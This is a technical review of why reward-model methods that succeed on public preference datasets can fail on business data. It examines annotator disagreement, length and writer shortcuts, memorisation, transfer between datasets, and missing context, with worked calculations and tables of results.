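Two experts score 1 if they pick the same winner, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other sees a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. A set of comparisons with many ties can therefore reach 71% agreement in quite different ways from a set with none.

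Agreement also depends on how often one side wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two experts who each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues note that agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

The automated grader's 66% agreement rate leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which it could not grade reliably. Some required internet access, some programming languages other than Python, and others involved sound that the grader handles poorly. A company with many such tasks should expect lower agreement.

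GDPval's tasks are probably specified more clearly than everyday work. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the task environments of another benchmark, APEX-Agents, as messier. OpenAI also tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data or how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work on these prompts lower, mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment removed context from the model doing the work, so it doesn't directly show how missing context affects judges.

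A second professional benchmark had similar results. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between automated and human scores, close to the correlation among the human graders. The graders later approved 96% of the automated scores, but seeing those scores first may have made them more willing to agree.

### How disagreement shrinks a gain

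A simple calculation shows how much this level of disagreement could hide. Suppose that one response in every pair is really better, and that each judge picks it with probability a, independently of the other judges and equally often for every pair. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If A is 0.71, a is about 0.824. A perfect reward model would match a judge's label only 82% of the time, because the label is wrong in the other 18% of cases.

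A reward model that picks the better response with probability t matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

$$ta + (1-t)(1-a) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,t$$

A measured accuracy of 66% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 75%. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 0.65 here, so a true improvement of 4 points appears as 2.6. The table gives the results for other levels of agreement. Its last column shows how many times more test pairs a team would need to be as sure of the gain as with perfect labels.

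| Agreement between judges | Score of a perfect reward model | A true 4-point gain appears as | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 3.6 points | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 89% | 3.1 points | 1.7 times |
| 71% | 82% | 2.6 points | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 72% | 1.8 points | 5 times |
| 55% | 66% | 1.3 points | 10 times |
| 51% | 57% | 0.6 points | 50 times |

Suppose two reward models choose differently on 200 of 1,000 test pairs. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, whether the labels are clean or noisy. With clean labels, a gain of 4 points is 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as real. With GDPval's level of agreement, the same gain appears as 2.6 points, or 1.8 standard errors, and many would attribute it to chance.

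The calculation is only an illustration, and GDPval may not fit its assumptions. The published agreement gives half credit for ties, which the formula does not allow for. Pairs also differ in difficulty, which can change the result considerably. If 42% of the pairs are so clear that every judge gets them right and the other 58% are coin tosses, agreement is still 71%, but a perfect reward model scores 71% rather than 82%. The grader's 66% would then mean that it gets 88% of the clear pairs right, and a 4-point gain on those pairs would raise its overall score by only 1.7 points. As long as judges do no worse than chance on any pair, 71% agreement means that a perfect reward model could score anywhere from 71% to 82%.

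Collecting more judgements per pair reduces the noise but is expensive for professional work. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for a pair on which people would split evenly, 97 judgements are needed to estimate the split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Patwardhan and colleagues put one expert review at 109 minutes and $86. At that rate, 97 judgements of a single pair would take about 176 hours and cost more than $8,000.

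### Experiments that add noise on purpose

The calculation covers noise in the test labels. Noise in the training labels can also make the reward model worse, and researchers test this by corrupting labels in public datasets and retraining. These experiments use real comparisons from general chat data, but the noise is simulated because a program chooses which labels to corrupt.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF at rates from 0% to 50%. With 10% of the labels swapped, one small reward model's pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and it stayed above 61% until more than 30% were swapped. The average gap between the two responses' scores shrank much sooner. It had halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for this model, and about 33% for another. Bradley-Terry training makes this likely. If people prefer a response 90% of the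 time, swapping 16% of the labels lowers its share of wins in the data to about 77%. The score difference that fits the data then falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the same response still scores higher.

Anthropic's production attempt also failed because of weak margins. The model that produced them had not yet trained on the preference labels, so noise in those labels cannot have caused the weak margins, but near-equal responses could have.

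*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) isolates the harm that noisy labels do in training, because it trained reward models on corrupted labels but tested them on clean ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without added noise, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were. When half the labels are random, about a quarter are wrong, which corresponds to about 63% agreement in the calculation above. Even noise worse than GDPval's therefore lowered accuracy by less than nine points. Accuracy fell least on safety comparisons, perhaps because people find them easier to judge.

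Differences between real datasets can be larger. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF and two other public datasets scored no higher than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat category, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. They see label quality as the main reason, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

Removing close pairs before training can help too. Lin and colleagues kept only pairs whose responses an initial reward model scored far apart, and reported higher "calibrated accuracy" and better assistants after reinforcement learning. Calibrated accuracy is calculated from the gaps between the model's own scores, so it can rise when the model becomes more confident, even if the model doesn't pick the better response more often.

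Most such experiments spread the noise evenly. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped up to 30% of the labels in a public dataset at random, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) swapped 20% or 40% in each of three datasets. Real disagreement is probably less even. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that it concentrates on complex and ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a wrong label depend on features of the pair, such as length. Accuracy dropped sharply as wrong labels increased, though less for methods designed for noisy labels than for standard ones. These models learned directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

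If a team knows the share of wrong labels, ε, it can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy model on preference pairs without a reward model. The correction multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss for the opposite label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. This divisor equals 2a − 1 in the calculation above, because ε is 1 − a. The correction removes the average distortion but cannot restore lost information. With 18% of the labels wrong, dividing by 0.65 enlarges random fluctuations by about half.

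### What random noise cannot explain

At 71% agreement, random errors in the test labels would remove between a third and three-fifths of a gain that is spread evenly across the clear pairs, but in practice gains have sometimes almost disappeared. For a true gain of 4 points to appear as half a point under evenly spread noise, agreement between two judges would have to be as low as 51%. A team that sees a drop this large but measures much higher agreement on its own data needs a further explanation.

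Random noise in the test labels also doesn't explain the low performance gap recovered (PGR) in OpenAI's experiment on ChatGPT preferences. If the noise is evenly spread and a fraction a of the test labels are correct, both the numerator and the denominator of PGR are multiplied by 2a − 1, which cancels out. The noise makes PGR less precise, but on average it would not turn a value above 0.5 into one near 0.1. Noise in the training labels does not cancel and could have contributed to the low PGR.

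Evenly spread noise also doesn't change which of two reward models scores higher on average, although it can do so by chance in a small test. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking in a test of any size. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the longer response is worse, but annotators mark it as better. Model A picks the truly better response in all 20, and Model B picks the longer one. Each is right on 60 of the other 80 pairs. Model A's true accuracy is 80% and Model B's is 60%, but the labels give A 60% and B 80%. Uneven noise can also reverse the ranking, even without bias, if the better model's advantage is mostly on pairs that annotators decide almost at random.

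In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on pure noise still ranked responses by length rather than at random. Position may also matter. HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could not tell whether the order had influenced the annotators or stronger models had written more of the second responses.

Automated graders have systematic errors of their own. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, an open-source version of the benchmark, reports that the grader gave GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting a score of 47.3% (± 6.2 points). OpenAI's official leaderboard gave 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% with ties included. Favouritism towards OpenAI models may explain some of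 the difference, as may random grading errors, which pull any win rate towards 50%. GPT-5 also had different tools in the two tests, which may have affected its scores.

The 66% figure does not apply to newer GDPval graders, which use other models and methods. In *BRIDGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored each deliverable from 1 to 5 without seeing a human professional's version. *BRIDGE* describes these scores as at best a proxy for experts' pairwise preferences. Artificial Analysis assigns each comparison to one of three models from different developers, hides which model produced which deliverable, and counts ties as half a win for each side, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Dividing the comparisons among three judges reduces the influence of any one judge's favouritism, but not of biases that all three share.

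Work by strong models is also hard to rank. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from late 2026, the top two models are rated 1866 and 1857, each with a margin of error of about 26. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 9-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. On another benchmark, Artificial Analysis began to estimate the judges' quality along with the models' strength. The ratings shifted, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, as one would expect if most of the judges' errors were random.

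Finally, disagreement need not involve any error. Suppose 70% of a company's customers prefer brief replies and 30% prefer warm ones. Two customers chosen at random agree 58% of the time, and the calculation above would count the minority's preferences as mistakes. Averaging over more people does not show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from different preferences, because either can cancel out and leave a stable average. In a test on German tax law for *SteuerLLM* (2026), graders disagreed considerably about individual statements, yet their average scores correlated well with an automated grader's (rank correlation 0.718 over 59 statements). If the disagreement comes from groups with different aims, a reward model trained on the pooled labels will learn the majority's preference, and reducing labeling errors will not help it serve the rest.

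## Second explanation: reward models learn features of one dataset

A reward model can also fail on business data after training on good labels. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a reason for the preference. Length, tone and the writing habits of a particular language model can all become shortcuts. Relying on a shortcut lowers the training loss and raises accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, so an ordinary test does not reveal the problem. When the feature does not predict the label in business data, the model loses that added accuracy.

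A mild imbalance in the data is enough to give a reward model a strong bias. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer response wins only 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, yet reward models trained on such data score responses in a way that correlates strongly with length. The paper's own reward model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and trained on public pairs, showed a large effect on RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer had the richer style, which is worse than guessing.

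Who wrote each reply could matter even more in the move to business data. In HelpSteer3, two different models answered each prompt, so a reward model can gain accuracy by recognising the habits of the better one. At Airbnb, the company's own support system wrote both suggestions. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy on public pairs from 70% to 74% only by helping the reward model tell writers apart. If the booking company retrains with that method on pairs where one model wrote both replies, it gains nothing even if its labels are clean, whereas random label noise alone would only have shrunk the gain.

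### Training the same reward model 25 times

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such features in two sets of general chat data. For PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to chatbots and rated each response from 1 to 100. Each conversation began with up to four responses from a pool of 21 models, and the highest-rated model wrote all the later responses. For COMMUNITY, users picked the best of four responses from one Llama model. The researchers used its English part, with about 770 users in India and the United States. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs, and the English part of COMMUNITY has about 137,000.

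The researchers drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They assigned whole users rather than single pairs, so that a model could not learn somebody's taste from their other conversations. They then calculated the counterfactual memorisation (CM) of each pair:

$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\text{average } P(\text{correct})}_{\text{models that trained on the pair}} - \underbrace{\text{average } P(\text{correct})}_{\text{models that did not}}$$

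Here P(correct) is the probability that a model gives to the recorded choice. Suppose a user preferred a one-line answer to a page-long one. If the 20 models that trained on this pair give the short answer a 90% chance on average, and the other five give it 30%, CM is 0.60. The models got the pair right only by memorising it. For a pair where the long answer won, the averages might be 97% and 92%, so CM is 0.05. A pair that the models get wrong whether or not they trained on it, with averages of 35% and 30%, also has a CM of 0.05, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

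To find out what distinguished the memorised pairs, they described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict CM from these features, and used a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The features explained 39% of the variation in CM for PRISM and about a third for COMMUNITY.

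### What the models memorised

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. When a response from a generally popular model lost, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they had not. They had learned to favour responses from certain language models and had to memorise the exceptions. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' own, and popular models probably do write better answers on average. But a model's style is no reason to prefer a particular answer, and the ranking doesn't help with models outside the 21.

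COMMUNITY has only one writer, so the difference there was between users instead. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These users had similar English and topics to the others, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trace of how the dataset was collected. Because education and recruitment wave almost coincide, these users may simply have had different preferences. Either explanation is worrying for a company, because its customers are also a new group.

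As the shortcut explanation predicts, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response on unseen pairs, and they had to memorise the cases where that response lost. In a separate analysis of the models' internal representations of PRISM pairs, the most heavily memorised preferred responses were short, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured responses that complied with a request and had to memorise the cases where a refusal was preferred. In the cancelled-flight example, both tendencies favour Reply A, which is longer and promises the full refund. Flattery and similar behaviour contributed little overall.

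The fourth finding is that a large gap between a user's ratings, which marks an easy pair, strongly predicted success on training pairs but was a much weaker predictor on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a model would do better to learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorize only the difficult ones. For PRISM, the researchers had built the rating gap into the training loss, which may have encouraged the effect. But the pattern was the same for COMMUNITY, where they left the gap out of the loss and estimated it from prompts that several users had answered.

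The models are small, with one billion parameters, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights. They trained for three passes over the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Only five models per pair were trained without it, so estimates for single pairs are noisy. A check on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model, using eight models that trained on each pair and two that did not, gave results that correlated strongly with those of the smaller model and pointed to the same features. The larger model memorised slightly more. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters, and their analysis finds associations rather than causes.

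### Moving between public datasets

If reward models learn the features of one dataset, they should do worse on another with the same general aim. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this for weak-to-strong supervision in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used three public datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a weak teacher model on true labels from half of one dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained a strong student model on those labels. They then tested both models on that dataset's test set and on the test sets of the other two datasets in the same category, from which neither model had seen any examples. They did this with a Llama pair and a Qwen pair, and averaged the results over three runs.

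They report three measures besides performance gap recovered (PGR), all in percentage points. The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source dataset. The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score subtracts any loss on the source:

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{out-of-distribution gain} - \max(0,\ \text{teacher} - \text{student on the source})$$

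The table shows pairwise accuracies for Qwen, in percent. Each column heading gives the training dataset, then the test dataset. The ceiling model's true labels come from the training dataset. SEAM is an earlier method in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each response and the weak model makes the final choice. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

| Reward model | PKU → PKU | PKU → Anthropic Harmless | PKU → RAIL | HelpSteer3 → HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback |
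|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 87.97 | 63.58 | 81.50 | 75.74 | 59.43 | 67.42 |
| Strong ceiling | 88.05 | 64.53 | 81.50 | 79.23 | 58.40 | 71.88 |
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 88.79 | 64.93 | 83.35 | 72.68 | 59.39 | 67.59 |
| Confidence loss | 89.20 | 63.19 | 83.04 | 73.44 | 57.85 | 71.82 |
| SEAM | 91.33 | 55.09 | 78.83 | 64.15 | 67.63 | 73.21 |
| Representation anchoring | 90.18 | 65.01 | 82.43 | 76.07 | 56.82 | 72.11 |

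The confidence loss, which had done very well on OpenAI's language benchmarks, reached a PGR of 1,537.5% on PKU. The figure is so high because the student scored 1.23 points above its teacher, while the gap between teacher and ceiling was only 0.08 points, or about one pair in a test of 1,222. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored 0.39 points below its teacher, but that difference is within the variation between training runs, and on RAIL the student gained 1.54 points. Le and colleagues present the method as succeeding on OpenAI's benchmarks and failing elsewhere, but these results are better evidence that PGR is unreliable than that the method fails to transfer.

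SEAM failed more clearly. It had the highest accuracy on PKU but fell 8.5 points below the teacher on Anthropic Harmless and 2.7 below it on RAIL. When trained on HelpSteer3, it had the lowest accuracy on that dataset and the highest on both others. Its net transfer score on Anthropic Helpful was −3.39, which is its out-of-distribution gain of 8.20 points minus its loss of 11.59 on HelpSteer3. A company that will never use the source dataset has no reason to subtract that loss.

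The full accuracy results are better than the paper's title suggests, because weak-to-strong learning itself carried over between these datasets. Students with ordinary training beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets. They gained an average of 2.4 points in those tests, twice the 1.2 points they gained on the dataset they were trained on.

Improvements to the method carried over much less reliably, and they are closer to what a team tests when it tries a new technique on toy data. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on the source dataset in six of 12 settings. In those six settings, it won only five of 12 tests on other datasets. Across all 24 tests on other datasets, the difference between the methods had the same direction as on the source dataset 13 times, about as often as expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, since many of the differences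 were under a point, but a team could not have used the source result to decide which method to use on another dataset.

These figures may also help explain why the confidence loss failed on ChatGPT's preference data. If the technique is also unreliable on clean public preferences, that failure may have had little to do with the data coming from a business. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used models of very different sizes.

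### Anchoring the model to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal representations towards features of that dataset and away from more general ones it acquired in pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model as it was before training. At every token of both responses, it compares the student's final hidden state h (the list of numbers from which the model computes its score) with the frozen copy's state h⁰, and it adds a penalty for the distance:

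$$L = L_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (h - h^0)^2$$

The student can still learn the teacher's preferences, but is penalized for moving far from where it started. The researchers set λ to 0.0001. Using the frozen copy made training take about 14% longer in a sample run, and they discard the copy after training.

Anchoring beat ordinary training on the source dataset in 11 of 12 settings and tied in the other. It also did better in 17 of the 24 tests on other datasets according to the accuracy table, although a few entries in that table differ from the gains reported in the main results by up to one percentage point. The largest improvement came when the Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Stopping training early or penalising changes to the weights also helped in that setting. The weight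 penalty beat anchoring on UltraFeedback but helped much less on Anthropic Helpful.

With Qwen, the same move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful failed. The anchored student scored 56.8%, below both its teacher and the student with ordinary training. Changing the anchoring strength or the layer did not solve the problem. The weakest of the three strengths worked best, however, so the researchers may not have found the best value. The ceiling model, trained on true HelpSteer3 labels, also scored lower on Anthropic Helpful than the weak teacher, so better HelpSteer3 labels would not have helped either.

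It is uncertain how much of the lost accuracy comes from shortcuts. Averaged over all the moves between datasets, a strong model trained on true labels from one dataset scored 5.22 points lower on another than a strong model trained on that other dataset's own labels. Weak labels lowered accuracy by another 1.15 points with ordinary training and by 0.23 with anchoring. Most of the loss therefore comes from the change of dataset, but the datasets differ in their prompts, writers, judges and instructions all at once, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. A model that learned HelpSteer3's preferences perfectly, without any shortcut, could still lose accuracy on another dataset because that dataset's judges had different preferences.

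The direction of the length cue cannot be the cause here. A rule that always picks the longer response would score 59% on Anthropic Helpful and 56% on both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. It would score below 50% on all three harmlessness datasets, down to 34% on RAIL. Relying on length would therefore substantially reduce accuracy only in transfer between helpfulness and harmlessness data, which the study did not test.

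Shortcuts explain Anthropic's production failure even less well. Anthropic trained the student afresh on production pairs, so it couldn't have carried over shortcuts from the public data, and the margins were already weak before that training. A feature of the public dataset could still have contributed to the difference in results. The two responses in each public pair came from different writers, which may have made it easier for the untrained model to favour one. If one model wrote both responses in most of the production pairs, that advantage would have been missing there, and the method's public success would have depended partly on the dataset.

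### When style does not explain the score

Some benchmarks are built to prevent shortcuts, and reward models still have trouble with them. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed a user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Because the pairs are synthetic, there is a real risk that the text contains hidden cues to which response is the chosen one. *Personalized RewardBench* reports three tests for such cues. In the first, the two responses in a pair shared much of their vocabulary, but the chosen one shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the user's criteria as the rejected one did. In the second, simple classifiers scored between 61% and 65% at identifying the chosen response from style alone, using either the frequencies of 150 function words or five measures such as length and punctuation. In the third, another language model paraphrased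 every response, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points.

The researchers conclude that stylistic shortcuts do not account for the scores. The paraphrase test is their strongest evidence because it changes the wording that a shortcut would depend on, although it may leave length mostly unchanged. The classifier test is weaker evidence because 65% accuracy is well above chance and close to what many full reward models achieve on the benchmark, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's pairs. General quality may also explain some of the accuracy. Human raters gave the chosen responses 4.9 out of 5 or higher for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6, so a reward model could often pick correctly without any information about the user.

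### When style is a reason

Sometimes people do want a particular length or tone. The support agent in the cancelled-flight example rewrote Reply B because it sounded curt, and a reward model that ignored tone would miss that problem. A feature is a shortcut only if it doesn't influence people's choices, and preference labels alone are rarely enough to tell whether it does.

Treating a real preference as a bias lowers accuracy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affected their reward model's performance on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs to make the model rely less on style, and retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where the wrong answer had the richer style, but fell by 14.0 points where the right answer had it. The overall score barely changed. If a company's customers preferred the richer style in 60% of pairs and the plainer one in 40%, and the same changes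 applied, the correction would add 0.4 × 14.2 points and subtract 0.6 × 14.0, a net loss of 2.7 points.

The correction also caused accuracy to collapse on harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and the researchers traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs. The new weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a Llama model. The style bias therefore seems to come largely from the data rather than from one model's quirks.

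### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such side effects are to be expected. Spurious features tend to occur together, so if training can no longer raise the score through one of them, it may turn to the next. They demonstrated this by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on general chat prompts. From the reward model's score they subtracted a penalty for length:

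$$\text{adjusted reward} = \text{reward} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

With λ at 4, a response of 300 tokens loses 12 points. The penalty made responses shorter, but the model also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes. The experiment doesn't show how the penalty caused them. The reward model may already have given confident answers higher scores, as the researchers' account implies, or the policy model may have dropped its caveats because they use up tokens.

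A test on fixed pairs can miss this. The usual correction estimates how strongly the scores depend on length in a fixed set of responses and removes that dependence, so it will appear to work when checked on the same set. Reinforcement learning then produces different responses, in which length, confidence and flattery may be related in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even with access to the true reward. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two policy models, with best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

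This makes the shortcut explanation less useful in practice for a team with business data. Even if the team correctly identifies length as the reason for a failure, removing the length shortcut may not produce a reward model that works.

### Learning from ties

Training on tied pairs can discourage shortcuts without anyone deciding in advance which features are bad. Suppose two replies to the traveller both explain the half refund correctly, one in 40 words and the other in 120, and the agent considers them equally good. Training can set the target for this pair to an even chance, so that any difference between the two scores raises the loss. If the reward model gives extra points for length, training on the tie pushes that bonus towards zero. If agents valued the extra detail, they would have chosen the longer reply instead of calling a tie, so the model can still learn a real preference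 for length.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises the main result on this technique, which Moya and colleagues (2026) obtained for direct preference optimisation (DPO). They traced a model's reliance on a spurious feature to two properties of the data: how much the feature favours the chosen responses on average, and how closely it correlates with features that matter. Training on ties reduced this reliance overall. *Selective Tie Learning* adds a way to choose the most useful ties when only some can be used. Since DPO uses no reward model, this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

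Many public datasets no longer contain such pairs. HelpSteer3's developers left ties out of training, and Le and colleagues removed pairs with equal scores from all their data. Keeping them conflicts with the advice to drop close pairs because their labels are noisy. When judges split at random on a pair, its label is a poor guide to which response is better, but if they split because the two responses are equally good, the pair is direct evidence that the remaining differences between them do not matter.

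## Third explanation: businesses want something different from what the toy task measures

A reward model can learn from clean labels, avoid every shortcut and still fail in a business, because the business and the toy task's annotators prefer different responses. The annotators judge which response is better in general. A company needs the response that suits its policies, customers, risks and costs, so it may have good reason to prefer the other response in the same pair. Most chatbot users might find a cautious answer about investments evasive, but a bank's lawyers may insist on it.

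A finished reward model chooses wrongly wherever the company's preferences differ from the toy task's, but a training method can learn those preferences from the company's labels. The exceptions are when the labels depend on information missing from the prompt, or when the method relies on which responses a pretrained model already rates as good.

### Two departments with opposite preferences

Suppose an insurer's system drafts two replies to each customer question, a short one and a full one that lists the exclusions. Sales staff supply 60% of the preference pairs and always prefer the short reply. Compliance staff supply the other 40% and always prefer the full one. The reward model's input includes the question and the replies, but not who judged them.

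The training loss is lowest when the model gives the short reply a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The short reply then scores higher in every pair, so the model is right on every sales pair and wrong on every compliance pair, and its accuracy is 60%. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model will help. If a new training method had raised accuracy on a toy task from 70% to 75%, the old and new methods would both score 60% here.

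Judges in the same department of this company always agree, but two judges chosen at random from the whole company agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), which looks almost like random judging.

If the team adds the judge's department to the prompt, the model can learn both rules. Without new labels, accuracy can rise from 60% to 100%, and the average loss can fall from 0.67 to nearly zero.

The team still has to decide which reply to send. Suppose the exclusions matter in exactly the 40% of cases that compliance staff judged. Sending the short reply in those cases costs the insurer $50 on average in complaints, and sending the full reply in the others costs $2 in lost sales. Always sending the short reply then costs an average of $20 per case, and always sending the full one costs $1.20. The reward model without context picks the short reply anyway, because the labels record which reply won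 but not how much a wrong choice costs.

### Adding the missing context

Researchers had long suggested telling reward models what a judgement depends on, but they had little public data for testing the idea. In 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues released datasets in which the context decides which response is better, alongside their paper *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They argue that many labels depend on unstated assumptions, such as whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor, and they link this to earlier studies in which annotators agreed only about 65% of the time.

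They also split a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference between two responses' scores and Δ̂ the model's estimate, with c for the true context and ĉ for the context the model assumes:

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le \underbrace{|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|}_{\text{error with the right context}} + \underbrace{|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|}_{\text{effect of assuming the wrong one}}$$

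Suppose the short reply's score minus the full reply's should be −2 for compliance staff. The model predicts −1.5 when its input identifies the judges as compliance staff, but here it predicts +2 because it scores the replies as if sales staff were judging. Of the total error of 4, 0.5 comes from inaccurate predictions of compliance's preferences and 3.5 from using the wrong department. More labels from compliance staff could reduce only the 0.5 portion.

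The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs for their main datasets. In one pair, the prompt requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay suits a reader who wants facts about nutrition and history, and the other suits a reader who wants the economic effects. Without that context, every reward model must score about 50%. When the researchers added a one-sentence criterion, an existing Mistral reward model's score rose from 51.0% to 86.7%, and a version they trained on such examples reached 98.5%. On a similar synthetic dataset from another team, the trained version's score rose from 51.7% to only 78.7%.

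The gains were much smaller on general chat data. On 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, the trained model scored 77.2% without context and 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and responses. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response had won, but then the context could reveal the answer. Guessing a context afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for recording it. A company often has the real context, such as the judge's department or the policy in force, but these results don't show how much that would help.

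Reward models can also fail to use the context they receive. Pitis and colleagues told several models to rate poor responses higher because the researchers were looking for bad examples. A model that followed this instruction would mostly pick the responses that people had rejected. UltraRM still picked the preferred response in 71.9% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction better, picking the preferred response in 39.3% of pairs. Adding "judge: compliance" to a prompt may therefore have little effect until the reward model has trained on examples where that text changes which response is preferred.

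A few examples of a judge's choices can partly replace a written description of the judge. In a simulation, GPT-4 Turbo labelled pairs as five imaginary users would. The trained reward model matched 52.8% of these labels without a user profile and 80.3% with the true profile. With a profile that GPT-4 inferred from only two of a user's choices, it matched 63.7%, and with one inferred from 32 choices, 76.2%. Real staff are likely to be less consistent than GPT-4 playing a role.

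### Preferences stated in the prompt

Yangyang Zhou and Yi-Chen Li built *RMGAP* to test whether current reward models can follow different preferences expressed in the prompt. It has 1,097 cases in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each case, language models wrote four responses to the same request that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each dimension has five levels, and any two responses had to differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each describing a situation where a different response is the right one. In one case, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise definition, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

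None of the 24 reward models exceeded 70% pairwise accuracy, and the Skywork-V2 Llama model, which scores 96.4% on RewardBench, reached 67.99%. When the models had to pick the right response from all four, the best score was 49.27%, while guessing would score 25%. Zhou and Li also paraphrased every prompt twice. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for the original prompt and both paraphrases in only 58% of cases, and the model with the highest best-of-four score did so in 16%.

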